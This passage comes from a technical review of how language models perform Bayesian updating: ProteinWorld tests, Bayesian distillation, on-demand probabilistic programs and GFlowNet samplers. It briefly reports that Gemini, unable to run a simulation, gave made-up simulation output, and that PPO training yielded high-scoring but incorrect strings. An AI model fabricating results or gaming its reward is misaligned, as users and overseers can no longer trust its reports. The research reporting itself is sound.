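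In the full results, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6) drifted far from the exact posterior within a few experiments when they answered without written reasoning. The three newer models also had a reasoning mode, which kept their divergence close to zero however many experiments they were given. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off for length.

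In the hard version, experiments are noisy and attributes depend on one another nonlinearly, so no formula gives the posterior. The researchers estimated it with 30,000 random draws per protein and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the example below, Gemini had seen two experimental results.

| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
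| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and reported made-up output. When told not to simulate, it replaced distributions with their averages and assigned zero probability to two proteins that should have had 42% between them. With a Python environment, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein, and its results were very close to the reference.

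Filbry and colleagues also tested whether poor updating leads to poor choices of experiment. After each result, a program chose the next experiment by calculating which one would most reduce the uncertainty in the model's stated beliefs. They compared this with a run that used exact Bayesian beliefs instead. Models without reasoning ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than the exact run. With reasoning, the larger Gemma 4 matched the exact run throughout the simple version, and Gemini with code matched it in the hard one.

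A companion test used the game of twenty questions with forty animals. This game has no exact posterior, so the researchers built a reference posterior from the model's own estimates of the answer to each question for each animal. The test therefore measures only self-consistency. Reasoning helped again, and the larger Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for ten questions. The researchers also compared models working alone with BED-LLM, a program that uses a language model only to estimate individual likelihoods and does the rest of the Bayesian calculation itself. Reasoning models did about as well alone as with BED-LLM.

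This is good evidence that amortized inference with a separate network for each problem is becoming less necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already an old model by the time of the study, so current ones should do at least as well. Language models use more computation, though, since they often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of words. The prompt also supplied everything a domain normally supplies, including the variables, the prior and the likelihoods, so the language model replaced only the calculation. On hard problems, it succeeded by writing a program for the probabilistic model it was given, which is close to what advocates of explicit models recommend.

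### Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian one

If a language model doesn't update correctly by itself, researchers can train it on the answers of a program that does. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) transferred the prior of a Bayesian model of language into a neural network. The network could then learn formal patterns from a few examples, as the Bayesian model could, and it could also learn parts of English syntax from ordinary text.

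*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to recommending flights. A simulated user has fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user chose. An exact Bayesian program reaches 81% accuracy after the fifth round. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was 37% accurate after both the first round and the last, compared with 33% for random guessing. Fine-tuning on the Bayesian program's recommendations raised its final accuracy to 76%, while fine-tuning on the users' actual choices raised it only to 61%, even though those were always correct. This is probably because nobody can know a user's preferences in the first round, so training on the correct answers there rewards lucky guesses, while the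 program's recommendations show what the evidence supports.

The skill carried over to subjects that were not in the training. Gemma's score rose from 37% to 66% on hotels, and from 54% to 73% on real products in an online shop, where writing an exact Bayesian model would be difficult. With human users, the fine-tuned models did better than the Bayesian program used to train them. People do not always choose according to their stated preferences, so the program's likelihood was wrong, and the language models handled the noise better. Even before fine-tuning, the models did well with human users, apparently because they already assigned a higher probability to a preference for cheap flights, while the program treated all preferences as equally likely. This result is the study's best evidence for the claim that general training can replace a specialist's prior.

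A later experiment found much less transfer. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses its own questions. On puzzles about hidden electronic circuits, the share it solved completely rose from zero to 93%. In a word-guessing game, the average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. In film recommendation, it picked the user's favourite film 34.5% of the time when it had to write out the program's beliefs before acting, against 8.5% when it copied only the actions. A 70-billion-parameter language model was a much worse teacher than the small Bayesian program.

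But when Li and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on the third, it did no better than before training, and in one of the three cases it did worse. The flight, hotel and shopping tasks all require guessing what a person likes from their choices, whereas the circuit, film and word puzzles involve different kinds of hidden fact and different kinds of question. Together, the two studies suggest that a language model can transfer a Bayesian procedure to new subject matter when the structure of the problem stays the same. A general question-answering model would face problems with all kinds of structure. Li and colleagues used only one small model and one training run per condition, and a larger model with a wider range of teachers might well do better.

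Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internals of the flight-recommending models. The Bayes-trained Gemma agreed with the exact program's choice 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from its middle layers with simple linear formulas. When they overwrote those layers with a different set of preferences, the recommendations mostly changed as Bayes' rule would require, scoring 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, while the other version scored 0.52. They conclude that the Bayes-trained model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, since its internal beliefs are only approximate. It also failed more often when the exact program was uncertain, which is when a probability matters most.

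In all of these studies, somebody first had to write a Bayesian model of a narrow task to use in training, though the fine-tuned network may no longer need it.

### Proofs and probabilities

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the most impressive recent support for Sutton's argument. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof came with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, and that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said its construction was completely new. Evidently a general system can search an enormous space of ideas and find one that experts had missed. That weakens the worry that a general model could never propose a theory that isn't already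 in its training text.

It is weaker evidence that the model would give that theory the right probability. Lean accepts or rejects every step, so a system can make thousands of attempts, keep the ones that pass and train on them. No program can check a single forecast, such as a 0.62 chance that protein B will rise, in the same way. Researchers can only score it together with many similar forecasts once the outcomes are known. ProteinWorld is an exception because its rules are fully stated, so a program can check a posterior as it would a proof. The language models did best when the rules were stated this way.

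### The result that would decide it

A change to ProteinWorld would test the view more directly. Researchers could replace the table of distributions in the prompt with raw measurements and invented research articles, some of them mistaken and many copied from one another. The models would have to find the variables and judge the sources for themselves. The researchers would know how they had generated the world, so they could still calculate the right posterior.

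Settling the question would require a test in real scientific fields. The test would compare an ordinary language model with specialists' Bayesian models, and with a network of the same size trained on LawZero's objective, using experiments finished after the training data were collected. The most informative questions would be those on which most published claims turn out to be wrong. If the ordinary model's probabilities on those questions were as good as those from the specialists' models, in fields where nobody had fine-tuned it or given it a list of variables, the narrow techniques would be unnecessary. If it did well on other questions but its answers to these still matched the literature, and larger models did the same, then it would have learned from predicting text what scientists write, and it would still need another method for working out whether they are right.

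## The case for building small models on demand

The ProteinWorld prompts gave the language models the variables, the prior and the likelihoods. Some researchers think a language model can supply those as well. On their view, when someone asks a question, a language model can write a small probabilistic model for it, and ordinary software can run Bayesian inference on that model. A general system then doesn't need one enormous posterior over statements about the world, and nothing has to carry over from one domain to another, because the system rebuilds the relevant structure for each question.

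The idea comes partly from cognitive science. Bayesian models predict human judgments well in many narrow tasks, but a model of basketball results with no variable for injuries can't use the news that the star player is hurt. People adjust at once. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, a group that includes Tenenbaum, suggest that people build a small mental model for each new situation. They express this as two approximations:

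P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

A is the answer, τ is the question with its evidence, and K is everything the reasoner knows. K′ is the part of K that seems relevant, and M is the small model built from it. With enough computing time, software can usually calculate the last term accurately, but whether that term is close to the first depends on what the language model put into M.

### From a question to a program

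A probabilistic program is ordinary code that makes random choices, so each run produces one way things might have gone. Wong and colleagues had Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, write such programs for short stories about sports.

The language model first translates the observations and questions into code, such as a line stating that Alice and Billy beat Carmen and David. It then describes in words which variables matter and how they are related, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster. Next it lists which variables depend on which, and finally it turns the description into a complete program. At each earlier stage it writes several candidates and keeps the one it rates highest, but at the last stage the system accepts the first program that runs.

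The software then runs the program many times and discards every run whose race results differ from the observed ones. If Alice is stronger than Carmen in 700 of the 1,000 remaining runs, the probability that she is stronger is 0.7.

Unlike Wong and colleagues' system, others also check how well the program fits the data and prompt the language model for a new program if the fit is poor.

### Whether it will rain tomorrow

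*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) uses a question simple enough to work through by hand. Someone has noted whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants to know whether it will rain on the next. The days were, in order, two wet, five dry, three wet, nine dry and three wet.

Suppose the language model first writes a program in which every day has the same unknown chance of rain, with all values equally likely beforehand. It rained on 8 of the 22 days, so the answer is (8 + 1) / (22 + 2), or about 0.38.

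That program fits the record badly. If the days were independent, every order of 8 wet and 14 dry days would be equally likely. The record changes between wet and dry only four times, and only about 0.3% of the possible orders have that few changes. Given this result, the language model writes a second program, with one chance of rain after a wet day and another after a dry day. Rain followed five of the first seven wet days, so the new answer is (5 + 1) / (7 + 2), or about 0.67.

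Both programs stay in the pool, and Bayes' rule weighs them. Because each contains unknown chances, its likelihood is an average over their possible values, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. It is about 1 in 7.4 million for the first program and 1 in 460,000 for the second. With equal priors, the second gets 94% of the weight:

0.94 × 0.67 + 0.06 × 0.38 ≈ 0.65

Domke had Llama 3.3 write 1,024 programs at once instead of revising one at a time, and 960 of them worked. Many treated the days as independent, and a simple average over all the programs gave 0.57. Weighting them by marginal likelihood gave 0.79, because most of the weight went to a single program that modelled dependence over several days. The same 22 days of data can therefore support 0.65 or 0.79, depending on which programs are included. Domke doesn't report what happened on the next day, but a single day would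 be little evidence of which figure was better.

### Experiments with sports and games

Wong and colleagues compared their system with people who judged hidden qualities, such as strength and effort, and predicted new matches in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The researchers explained how the variables were related in the first experiment, which had 78 participants, but only named them in the second, which had 80. In the third, 20 people judged stories to which other participants had added details, such as an energy drink or a pulled shoulder. The researchers also tested the same language model without a program, with and without written reasoning, and used hand-written programs in the first two experiments.

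The synthesized programs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. They matched human judgments better than the language model alone did, most clearly in the third experiment, although the two did about equally well on biathlon. The language model's estimates tended to shift too much after surprising results, so one unexpected loss could reverse its estimate of who was faster.

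This is good evidence that the procedure can cope with details nobody planned for, but its answers could match people's and still be wrong. The prompts also contained finished programs for the other two sports, and all three sports involve one lasting quality and one that varies between matches, so some structure did carry over through the examples. When a story said that an athlete had rolled an ankle in match 4, the system struggled to work out which matches that affected until the researchers added an example of how to represent the order of events. For the energy drink, one program multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. The language model made up that number, and a handful of match results can hardly test it.

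Games have rules that researchers can check. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested whether a system could infer the rules of ten simple video games from play and from other players' advice. A theory T is a program that specifies what each kind of object does, what happens when objects collide, and how to win or lose. With E for experience and L for the advice, the posterior is:

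P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior favours theories with fewer rules. To estimate P(E | T), the system replays its own actions under each theory and counts how often the observed events occur. Llama 3.1 estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the theory would write that advice. Even with five kinds of object, there are more than 10²⁰ theories, so the system keeps 20 and changes them one rule at a time.

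Within ten lives, this system solved all ten games, and the median person solved nine. A standard deep reinforcement-learning system completed no levels. Llama 3.1 playing by itself never completed more than one level of any game, though it is an old model and a current one might do much better. Advice from earlier players cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the system.

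About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, and both the person and the system that received it avoided them completely for the first three episodes. The system followed the bad advice because its formula assumes that the adviser believes the true theory, and has no variable for whether the adviser is mistaken. The system's theories are also limited to those that can be written in a game language that people designed, so the experiment shows efficient learning inside a known domain more than the construction of a new one.

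Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, gave a language model more freedom. Their system, OneLife, explores a survival game once, with no goals or rewards from the researchers. For every change OneLife observes, the language model writes a small law in Python with a condition and an effect, such as a rule for how zombies move. OneLife then fits a weight for each law to the observed changes, which pushes the weights of bad laws toward zero. This finds the best-fitting weights, not a posterior over them.

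In the main test, the learned model had to pick the true next state of the game from between 7 and 11 candidates. OneLife ranked it first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the researchers weighted the same kind of laws with an earlier method called PoE-World, and 8.5% for random guessing. OneLife did better than PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios. It also chose the better of two plans in all three planning tests, which would happen by chance one time in eight. These results are modest, given that the system could see the game's entire state. The setup deliberately excluded hidden causes, which are the main difficulty in most real questions.

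Hypotheses can also stay in ordinary language. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), one language model proposes written rules for a small text game in which water grows plants and plants feed animals. A second model, with those rules in its prompt, predicts what will happen next. The system always accepts new rules that make the observed events more probable. If new rules make the events ten times less probable, it accepts them 10% of the time, which helps it escape from poor rules that are hard to improve in small steps.

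Adding the rules improved predictions for every type of event, regardless of which hand-coded explorer collected the data. Random exploration did worst on events that need several steps, such as growing an animal. But the method is only loosely Bayesian. The acceptance rule gives the correct posterior only if the language model is as likely to propose a change as its reverse, and there's no reason to expect that. The method also gives up the exact calculation that makes programs attractive, because the second language model has to interpret the rules.

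### Model Discovery Agent

The best evidence comes from simulated science. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, August 2026) describes a system that uses a language model only to propose new models. Statistical software fits the models, weighs them by approximate marginal likelihood, and chooses the experiment on which the leading models disagree most. When the current models predict new data badly, the language model proposes more, based on the data and, where available, the existing models and their errors.

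Murphy tested it on three sets of simulated problems. The first, ChemBench, has 57 artificial worlds in which the task is to find a formula for the speed of a chemical reaction from seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. The agent starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. It needed far fewer experiments to predict well than either LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with automated formula search, or a language model that predicted directly from the data. In one world, the agent proposed new laws after 6 and 15 measurements because the existing ones fit poorly, and the second batch contained a law that sharply reduced the error.

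The agent did not always find the right law. For one reaction, the speed was proportional to a power of the concentration, so it kept rising as the concentration rose, but after 15 measurements the agent had chosen a formula that levels off. Its error was 0.115, above the pass mark of 0.05, while LLM-AutoSciLab scored 0.018. The agent also started with nine standard reaction mechanisms in its pool, and the benchmark consists of nine standard mechanisms and 48 compound ones, so a good part of the chemistry had been supplied in advance.

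The second set used 30 virtual diabetes patients, each with 13 hidden variables. After six episodes, four of which it chose itself, the agent had to predict blood glucose after new combinations of meals and insulin doses. It outperformed two conventional statistical methods and a language model that predicted directly. For one patient, the agent selected a model with extra hidden variables for the lingering effect of insulin and the delay in the glucose sensor, although nobody had given it a list that included them.

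In the third set, the agent had to predict the electrical activity of simulated neurons. Models that included random fluctuations did much better than models that left them out. For one neuron, the errors were 0.38 with fluctuations and 7.41 without. Both kinds of model beat a language model working alone. Murphy notes that the agent also used computing time for fitting and simulation, so the comparison covers how much data each method needs, not how much computation.

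### A cause that nobody wrote down

The language model chooses the variables before the software applies Bayes' rule. If the language model leaves out an important cause, the Bayesian model is misspecified, and nothing in the posterior shows the omission.

Suppose someone sleeps badly on half of all nights. After a bad night, this person drinks coffee 90% of the time and gets a headache 80% of the time. After a good night, both figures are 10%. Coffee has no effect on the headaches. A diary that records only coffee and headaches will show headaches on 73% of coffee days and 17% of other days.

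The person asks how often they would have headaches if they gave up coffee. A program in which coffee causes headaches, with no variable for sleep, gives 17%. The right answer is 45%, the same as now. More data makes the error worse in one respect, because it narrows the program's range around the wrong figure. After a thousand days, the 95% interval would be about 14% to 20%. The program would also pass the kind of check that the first rain program failed, since it reproduces the diary well.

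Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, found that between 15% and 47% of the working programs that language models wrote from scratch were statistically wrong, and ordinary software tests caught none of them. They also built 200 test cases with known faults. Statistical checks that compared the faulty program with a correct one caught 88% of these, including nearly all the cases with a missing variable. Without the correct program, the checks caught 62%, or 78% if software also fitted a small library of standard models. The correct programs could use the missing variables, so somebody had recorded them. In the coffee example nobody recorded sleep, so the same checks would find nothing wrong.

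One reply is that a language model can repair a program once it is told what is wrong. Xu and colleagues gave language models the results of the failed checks, and GPT-5.1's success rate on faults that are invisible in the code rose from 33% to 92%. Telling a model that its program had passed the ordinary software tests was worse than telling it nothing, apparently because the models then left the program unchanged. *RefineStat* (2025) applies a similar method to small open models, which rewrite the prior or the likelihood when a program fails its checks. Both methods still depend on the checks detecting the fault.

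Experiments are a stronger remedy. If the person gave up coffee for thirty days, they would have thirteen or fourteen headaches instead of the five the program predicts, which would be a good reason for the language model to look for another cause. The Model Discovery Agent uses experiments this way, which is probably why it does so well. But most people who ask a question want an answer without waiting for an experiment.

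### Sampling more programs

Domke addresses the problem of omission by asking for many programs and weighting each by how well it fits the data. This helps when the programs make different predictions about the collected data. In one problem, which was to estimate the amount of gold at each point along a rod, Llama wrote 16,384 programs. Only 192 worked with the smaller dataset, and three of those got almost all the weight. With 150 measurements, the weighted answer was clearly better than a simple average. Weighting brought no obvious improvement in two other problems, on opinion polls and city temperatures.

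Domke also proves that the number of programs needed can be very large when the language model rarely writes programs that fit the data well. If it writes a suitable program once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,024 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Variety therefore matters more than the quality of a typical program. Wong and colleagues found too little variety in their own system, which relied heavily on the examples in its prompt.

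Even a varied sample of programs doesn't settle the coffee question. Suppose coffee causes the headaches in half the programs, and bad sleep causes both the coffee drinking and the headaches in the other half. If they fit the diary equally well, the averaged answer is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 31%. This is an improvement because it is less confident than 17%. But more diary entries would not change it, so it depends entirely on how often the language model generates programs that include sleep.

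None of these experiments measures how often a language model omits an important cause when it answers a real question. Researchers could find out with completed medical trials. They would give the system only the observational records that existed before each trial, ask what the treatment would do, and compare its answer with the result. The language model would have to predate the trial, because otherwise its training data might include the outcome.

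### How this differs from the Explainer

LawZero's Explainer also picks out a few relevant unknowns for each question. In Bengio and colleagues' design, it can propose a structure for them, such as a causal graph, and can try several sets of unknowns and average the results. But the Predictor supplies every probability, whereas in an on-demand program the language model writes the priors and software calculates the rest.

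In theory, omissions are less serious for the Scientist AI than for a program. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would give the same answer whichever statements the Explainer chose, because its probabilities would already account for everything left out. If the Explainer left out sleep, the Predictor would still allow for it when estimating the effect of giving up coffee, whereas a program that left out sleep would not. In practice, the Predictor will only approximate the posterior, and a user can't inspect its reasons as easily as a program's code.

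One clear advantage of a program is that its probabilities are consistent by construction, whereas the Predictor has to learn to be consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current language models are already consistent. Each model gave the probability of an event directly. In separate conversations, it gave the probability of each possible explanation, and of the event given each explanation. If a model is consistent, averaging the event's probability over the explanations, weighted by how probable each one is, should reproduce the direct answer.

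For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two answers differed by less than two percentage points on average, so the best models may gain little consistency from software that does the averaging for them. Smaller models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were much less consistent, especially on claims that combined several uncertain parts. When a model's two answers disagreed strongly, averaging was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini, but the direct answer was more accurate on average for Haiku. Potash supplied the list of explanations, so the test did not measure whether the models would have thought of the right ones.

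The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model invent thousands of everyday scenarios and write a program for each. They ran the programs and trained small language models on the resulting posteriors to answer directly, a form of amortized inference in which each training example comes from a different program.

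The trained models came much closer to the programs' answers on new patterns of evidence and agreed better with human judgments. Training only on sports also improved their answers about healthcare. A version of Llama trained on these posteriors did better than one trained on Gemini's direct answers to the same questions. But the main score measures agreement with programs that a language model wrote. If those programs tend to leave out a certain kind of cause, the trained network will learn to leave it out too, and there will no longer be a program that someone could inspect to find the omission.

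## Can samplers trained on small graphs be trained on theories written in language?

When a language model writes a few hundred programs, ordinary software can score all of them. A general world model would face far more theories than any computer could score, so it needs a way to produce good theories directly, each about as often as its posterior probability says it should. GFlowNets can do this for small causal graphs. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, introduced a version called DAG-GFlowNet, and Bengio and colleagues cite it as an early implementation of training toward a posterior. (DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph".)

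### One arrow at a time

DAG-GFlowNet starts with a graph that has no arrows and adds them one at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to each arrow the program could add and to stopping, and the program samples one of these options. It rules out any arrow that is already there or that would close a loop, so every result is a valid causal graph.

The score of a graph G is its prior times the likelihood of the data D:

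R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G)

The program should end at each graph with probability proportional to that graph's score. To get there, training enforces a balance condition on every graph G and every graph G′ that has one more arrow:

R(G′) × B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

P(G′ | G) is the probability of adding the extra arrow. The program can reach the same graph by several routes, and B(G | G′) corrects for this. For example, the program can add three arrows in six different orders, so without the correction, graphs with many arrows would come up too often. A simple choice for B is one divided by the number of arrows in G′.

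Take two proteins and three graphs. The graph with no arrows scores 1, "A to B" scores 3 and "B to A" scores 3. (The two arrows score the same because observations alone often can't tell which way an arrow points.) After adding either arrow the program has to stop, since the reverse arrow would close a loop. P(stop | G′) is therefore 1, and so is B. For "A to B", the condition becomes:

3 × P(stop | no arrows) = 1 × P(add "A to B" | no arrows)

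Adding "A to B" and adding "B to A" must each be three times as probable as stopping. The three probabilities must sum to one, so the sampler must stop at once with probability 1/7 and add each arrow with probability 3/7. Both sides of the condition then equal 3/7.

An untrained network might give each option a probability of 1/3. The left side would then be 1 and the right side 1/3. The training penalty is the squared logarithm of their ratio, here (ln 3)², or about 1.2. Training adjusts the network to bring this penalty toward zero on all the pairs of graphs it tries.

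The condition uses only the ratio of two neighbouring scores, so there is no need to know that the scores sum to 7. This saves a lot of computation with ten variables, where the sum would have about 4 × 10^18 terms. In DAG-GFlowNet, the ratio also takes little computation, because the score is a product with one factor for each variable, and adding an arrow into B changes only B's factor.

### Tests on graphs of five to fifty variables

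Five variables can form 29,281 possible graphs, few enough for a computer to score every one. Deleu and colleagues generated 100 data points from each of 20 random networks and calculated the exact posteriors. They compared the exact probability of each arrow with how often the arrow appeared in the sampler's graphs, and did the same for longer causal paths. The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated. This is the best evidence that the training works as intended, although it checks features of the graphs, not the probability of each whole graph.

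On simulated data with 20 variables, DAG-GFlowNet recovered the true graph about as well as the other methods. It was still competitive with 50 variables, but its results varied more. Deleu and colleagues think the network was partly failing to fit the balance condition.

The real data were 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, which Deleu and colleagues compared with a reference graph of 17 arrows from earlier biological work. DAG-GFlowNet's graphs differed from the reference by an average of 22.9 arrows, counting those that were missing, extra or reversed. The other six methods scored between 18.1 and 23.3. A graph with no arrows would have scored 17, so none of the methods did well. All seven also scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on a measure of how well they ranked the reference arrows above the absent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleu and colleagues point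 out that the reference graph may itself be incomplete. A sampler could also match its posterior perfectly and still score this badly if the data or the assumptions behind the likelihood were poor.

A larger dataset shows more clearly how well the sampler itself works. It had 5,400 measurements of the same proteins, many from experiments that had disturbed particular proteins. An earlier study had calculated the exact posterior probability of each arrow, and those probabilities scored 0.816 on the ranking measure. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700, compared with 0.665 for an older sampling method. Even with just eleven variables, DAG-GFlowNet got only about 63% of the way from chance to the exact result.

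Deleu and colleagues found that training gets harder as the dataset grows. Suppose one extra arrow makes each measurement 1% more probable. With 100 measurements, the arrow multiplies the likelihood by about 2.7. With 5,400, it multiplies it by about 2 × 10²³, so the network has to fit enormous jumps in score between neighbouring graphs. Shrinking the scores would change the posterior the network is meant to match. Deleu and colleagues suggested starting with flattened scores and sharpening them gradually, but left this to future work. A world model would have a vastly larger dataset, so it would need this or a similar solution.

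The paper also compares DAG-GFlowNet with two methods based on variational inference, which takes a family of adjustable distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. One, BCD Nets, produced only two different graphs in 1,000 samples from the protein data. The other, DiBS, produced highly varied graphs, but many had very low scores and 1.5% contained loops. DAG-GFlowNet found many different high-scoring graphs, including groups of graphs that were indistinguishable given the data. This is an advantage for a system meant to retain rival explanations.

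### What came with the small graphs

A sampler building a graph of five variables has twenty arrows to choose from at the start and can add at most ten. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces at every step, so there are roughly 10^94 possible strings of just twenty pieces. Many different strings also express the same theory. For example, "A causes B" and "protein A activates protein B" describe the same graph, so a sampler of strings has to divide that graph's probability between them.

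The score also came from a formula. Deleu and colleagues assumed that every measurement recorded every variable, and for continuous data they assumed that effects were linear with bell-shaped noise. Those assumptions let them calculate the exact likelihood, averaged over all possible strengths of the arrows. In 2023, Deleu and other colleagues extended the method so that a single network samples the strengths together with the graph. The score then requires only the likelihood for one set of strengths. This allows many more kinds of model, but it must still be possible to calculate that likelihood.

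The smallest cases had known answers, so the researchers could check that a low training penalty meant an accurate posterior. Theories written in ordinary language have no such cases unless somebody builds them.

### Sampling a language model's hidden reasoning

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, a group that includes Bengio, moved the technique from graphs to text. They treat reasoning as a hidden step Z between a question X and an answer Y. A language model can easily calculate the probability of the whole string XZY, but it can't easily produce a Z that fits both the question and the answer, because it writes from left to right. The target is the posterior:

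p(Z | X, Y) ∝ p(XZY)

The right-hand side is the score. The sampler starts as a copy of the language model and adds one word piece at a time, just as DAG-GFlowNet adds one arrow at a time. Training uses a related balance condition that covers several steps at once.

In a simple demonstration, researchers prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximises reward, taught it to give valid numbers but did not remove its preferences, since every valid number earned the same reward. After GFlowNet training, the model gave each number almost equally often, and its divergence from the target distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

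In a more practical test, the model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepted only two at a time, so it had to plan the steps. The training problems had three or four numbers. The table shows the percentage of new problems each method solved.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
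| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO did badly partly because the language model's probabilities were a poor measure of how good the reasoning was. PPO produced strings that scored highly but did not even use the calculator correctly. The GFlowNet used the same kind of score but was less affected, apparently because it spread its samples over many strings instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones.

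Hu and colleagues also used the model to classify sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion. They had it generate ten possible reasons for each sentence and took the majority answer. With 10 labelled examples, it was 71.4% accurate, against 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 20 examples, the figures were 81.1% and 69.1%, but with 50, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%. In a story-completion task, GPT-4 gave the sentences filled in by the GFlowNet an average rating of 3.4, against 2.7 for those produced after supervised fine-tuning.

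These are impressive results for small models with little data, but the sampler is trained to match the language model's posterior, which may be wrong. Suppose an experiment raises protein A and protein B rises too. The language model gives "A causes B" a prior of 0.8, because most articles say so, and gives a shared cause 0.2. If the probability of the result is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second, the posterior for "A causes B" is about 0.95. If a careful reading of earlier experiments justified a prior of only 0.3, the right posterior would be about 0.66, but a perfect GFlowNet would still sample "A causes B" about 95% of the time. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and that it does not address hallucination or miscalibration.

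The 2026 Scientist AI design uses an Explainer to write statements, much as Hu and colleagues' sampler writes reasons, and a separate Predictor to estimate the probability that each statement is true. This experiment combines the two tasks. Separating them means that the probability of the Explainer writing a statement isn't used as the probability that the statement is true, which removes the problem of one theory having many wordings. Success at sampling reasons is therefore evidence mainly about the Explainer, while most of the difficulty lies with the Predictor.

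### From 6 billion parameters to 235 billion

Later work has applied the balance condition to much larger models that solve mathematics and programming problems. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters toward this target:

target(answer) ∝ reference(answer) × exp(β × reward)

The reference is the model before this training, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. Suppose 90% of the original model's correct answers use algebra and 10% use geometry. The target makes both routes far more common relative to wrong answers and keeps their ratio at nine to one, whereas a method that only maximises reward may drop geometry altogether. But the ratio comes from the original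 model and doesn't measure which route has better evidence behind it.

On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL improved average results by 10.0% over GRPO, a widely used reward-maximising method, and by 5.1% over PPO. Its solutions were also more varied. But the balance condition had to be changed for long answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over all its word pieces, up to about 8,000 here, and the training updates became unstable. Zhu and colleagues made training more stable by dividing the sum by the answer's length. They note that earlier GFlowNet work had avoided this problem because its objects were short and its spaces small.

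The fix changes the target, because it can raise the probability of a long answer more than that of a short one with the same reward. Suppose training aims to raise the average log-probability of each word piece by 0.01 for two equally rewarded correct answers. An answer of 100 pieces would become about 2.7 times as probable, and one of 1,000 pieces about 22,000 times as probable. The effect is small if all answers are about the same length, as they roughly are in mathematics. It would matter more for scientific theories, since the Scientist AI's prior is supposed to favour short ones.

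*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, applied the method to a model with 235 billion parameters. FlowRL uses a small extra network to estimate the total that makes the target probabilities sum to one. When the researchers replaced that network's output with random noise, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network had also made training unstable, with extreme updates in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL removes the network and estimates the total from the group of answers the model has just written for the same question. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO.

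On a model with 235 billion parameters, GFlowRL raised the average from 81.3% to 83.4%, while GRPO reached 82.4% and FlowRL failed to train at all. GFlowRL ran for only 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, because computing power was limited, and it was still improving when it stopped. The gain is small, but this kind of training evidently works on a very large language model.

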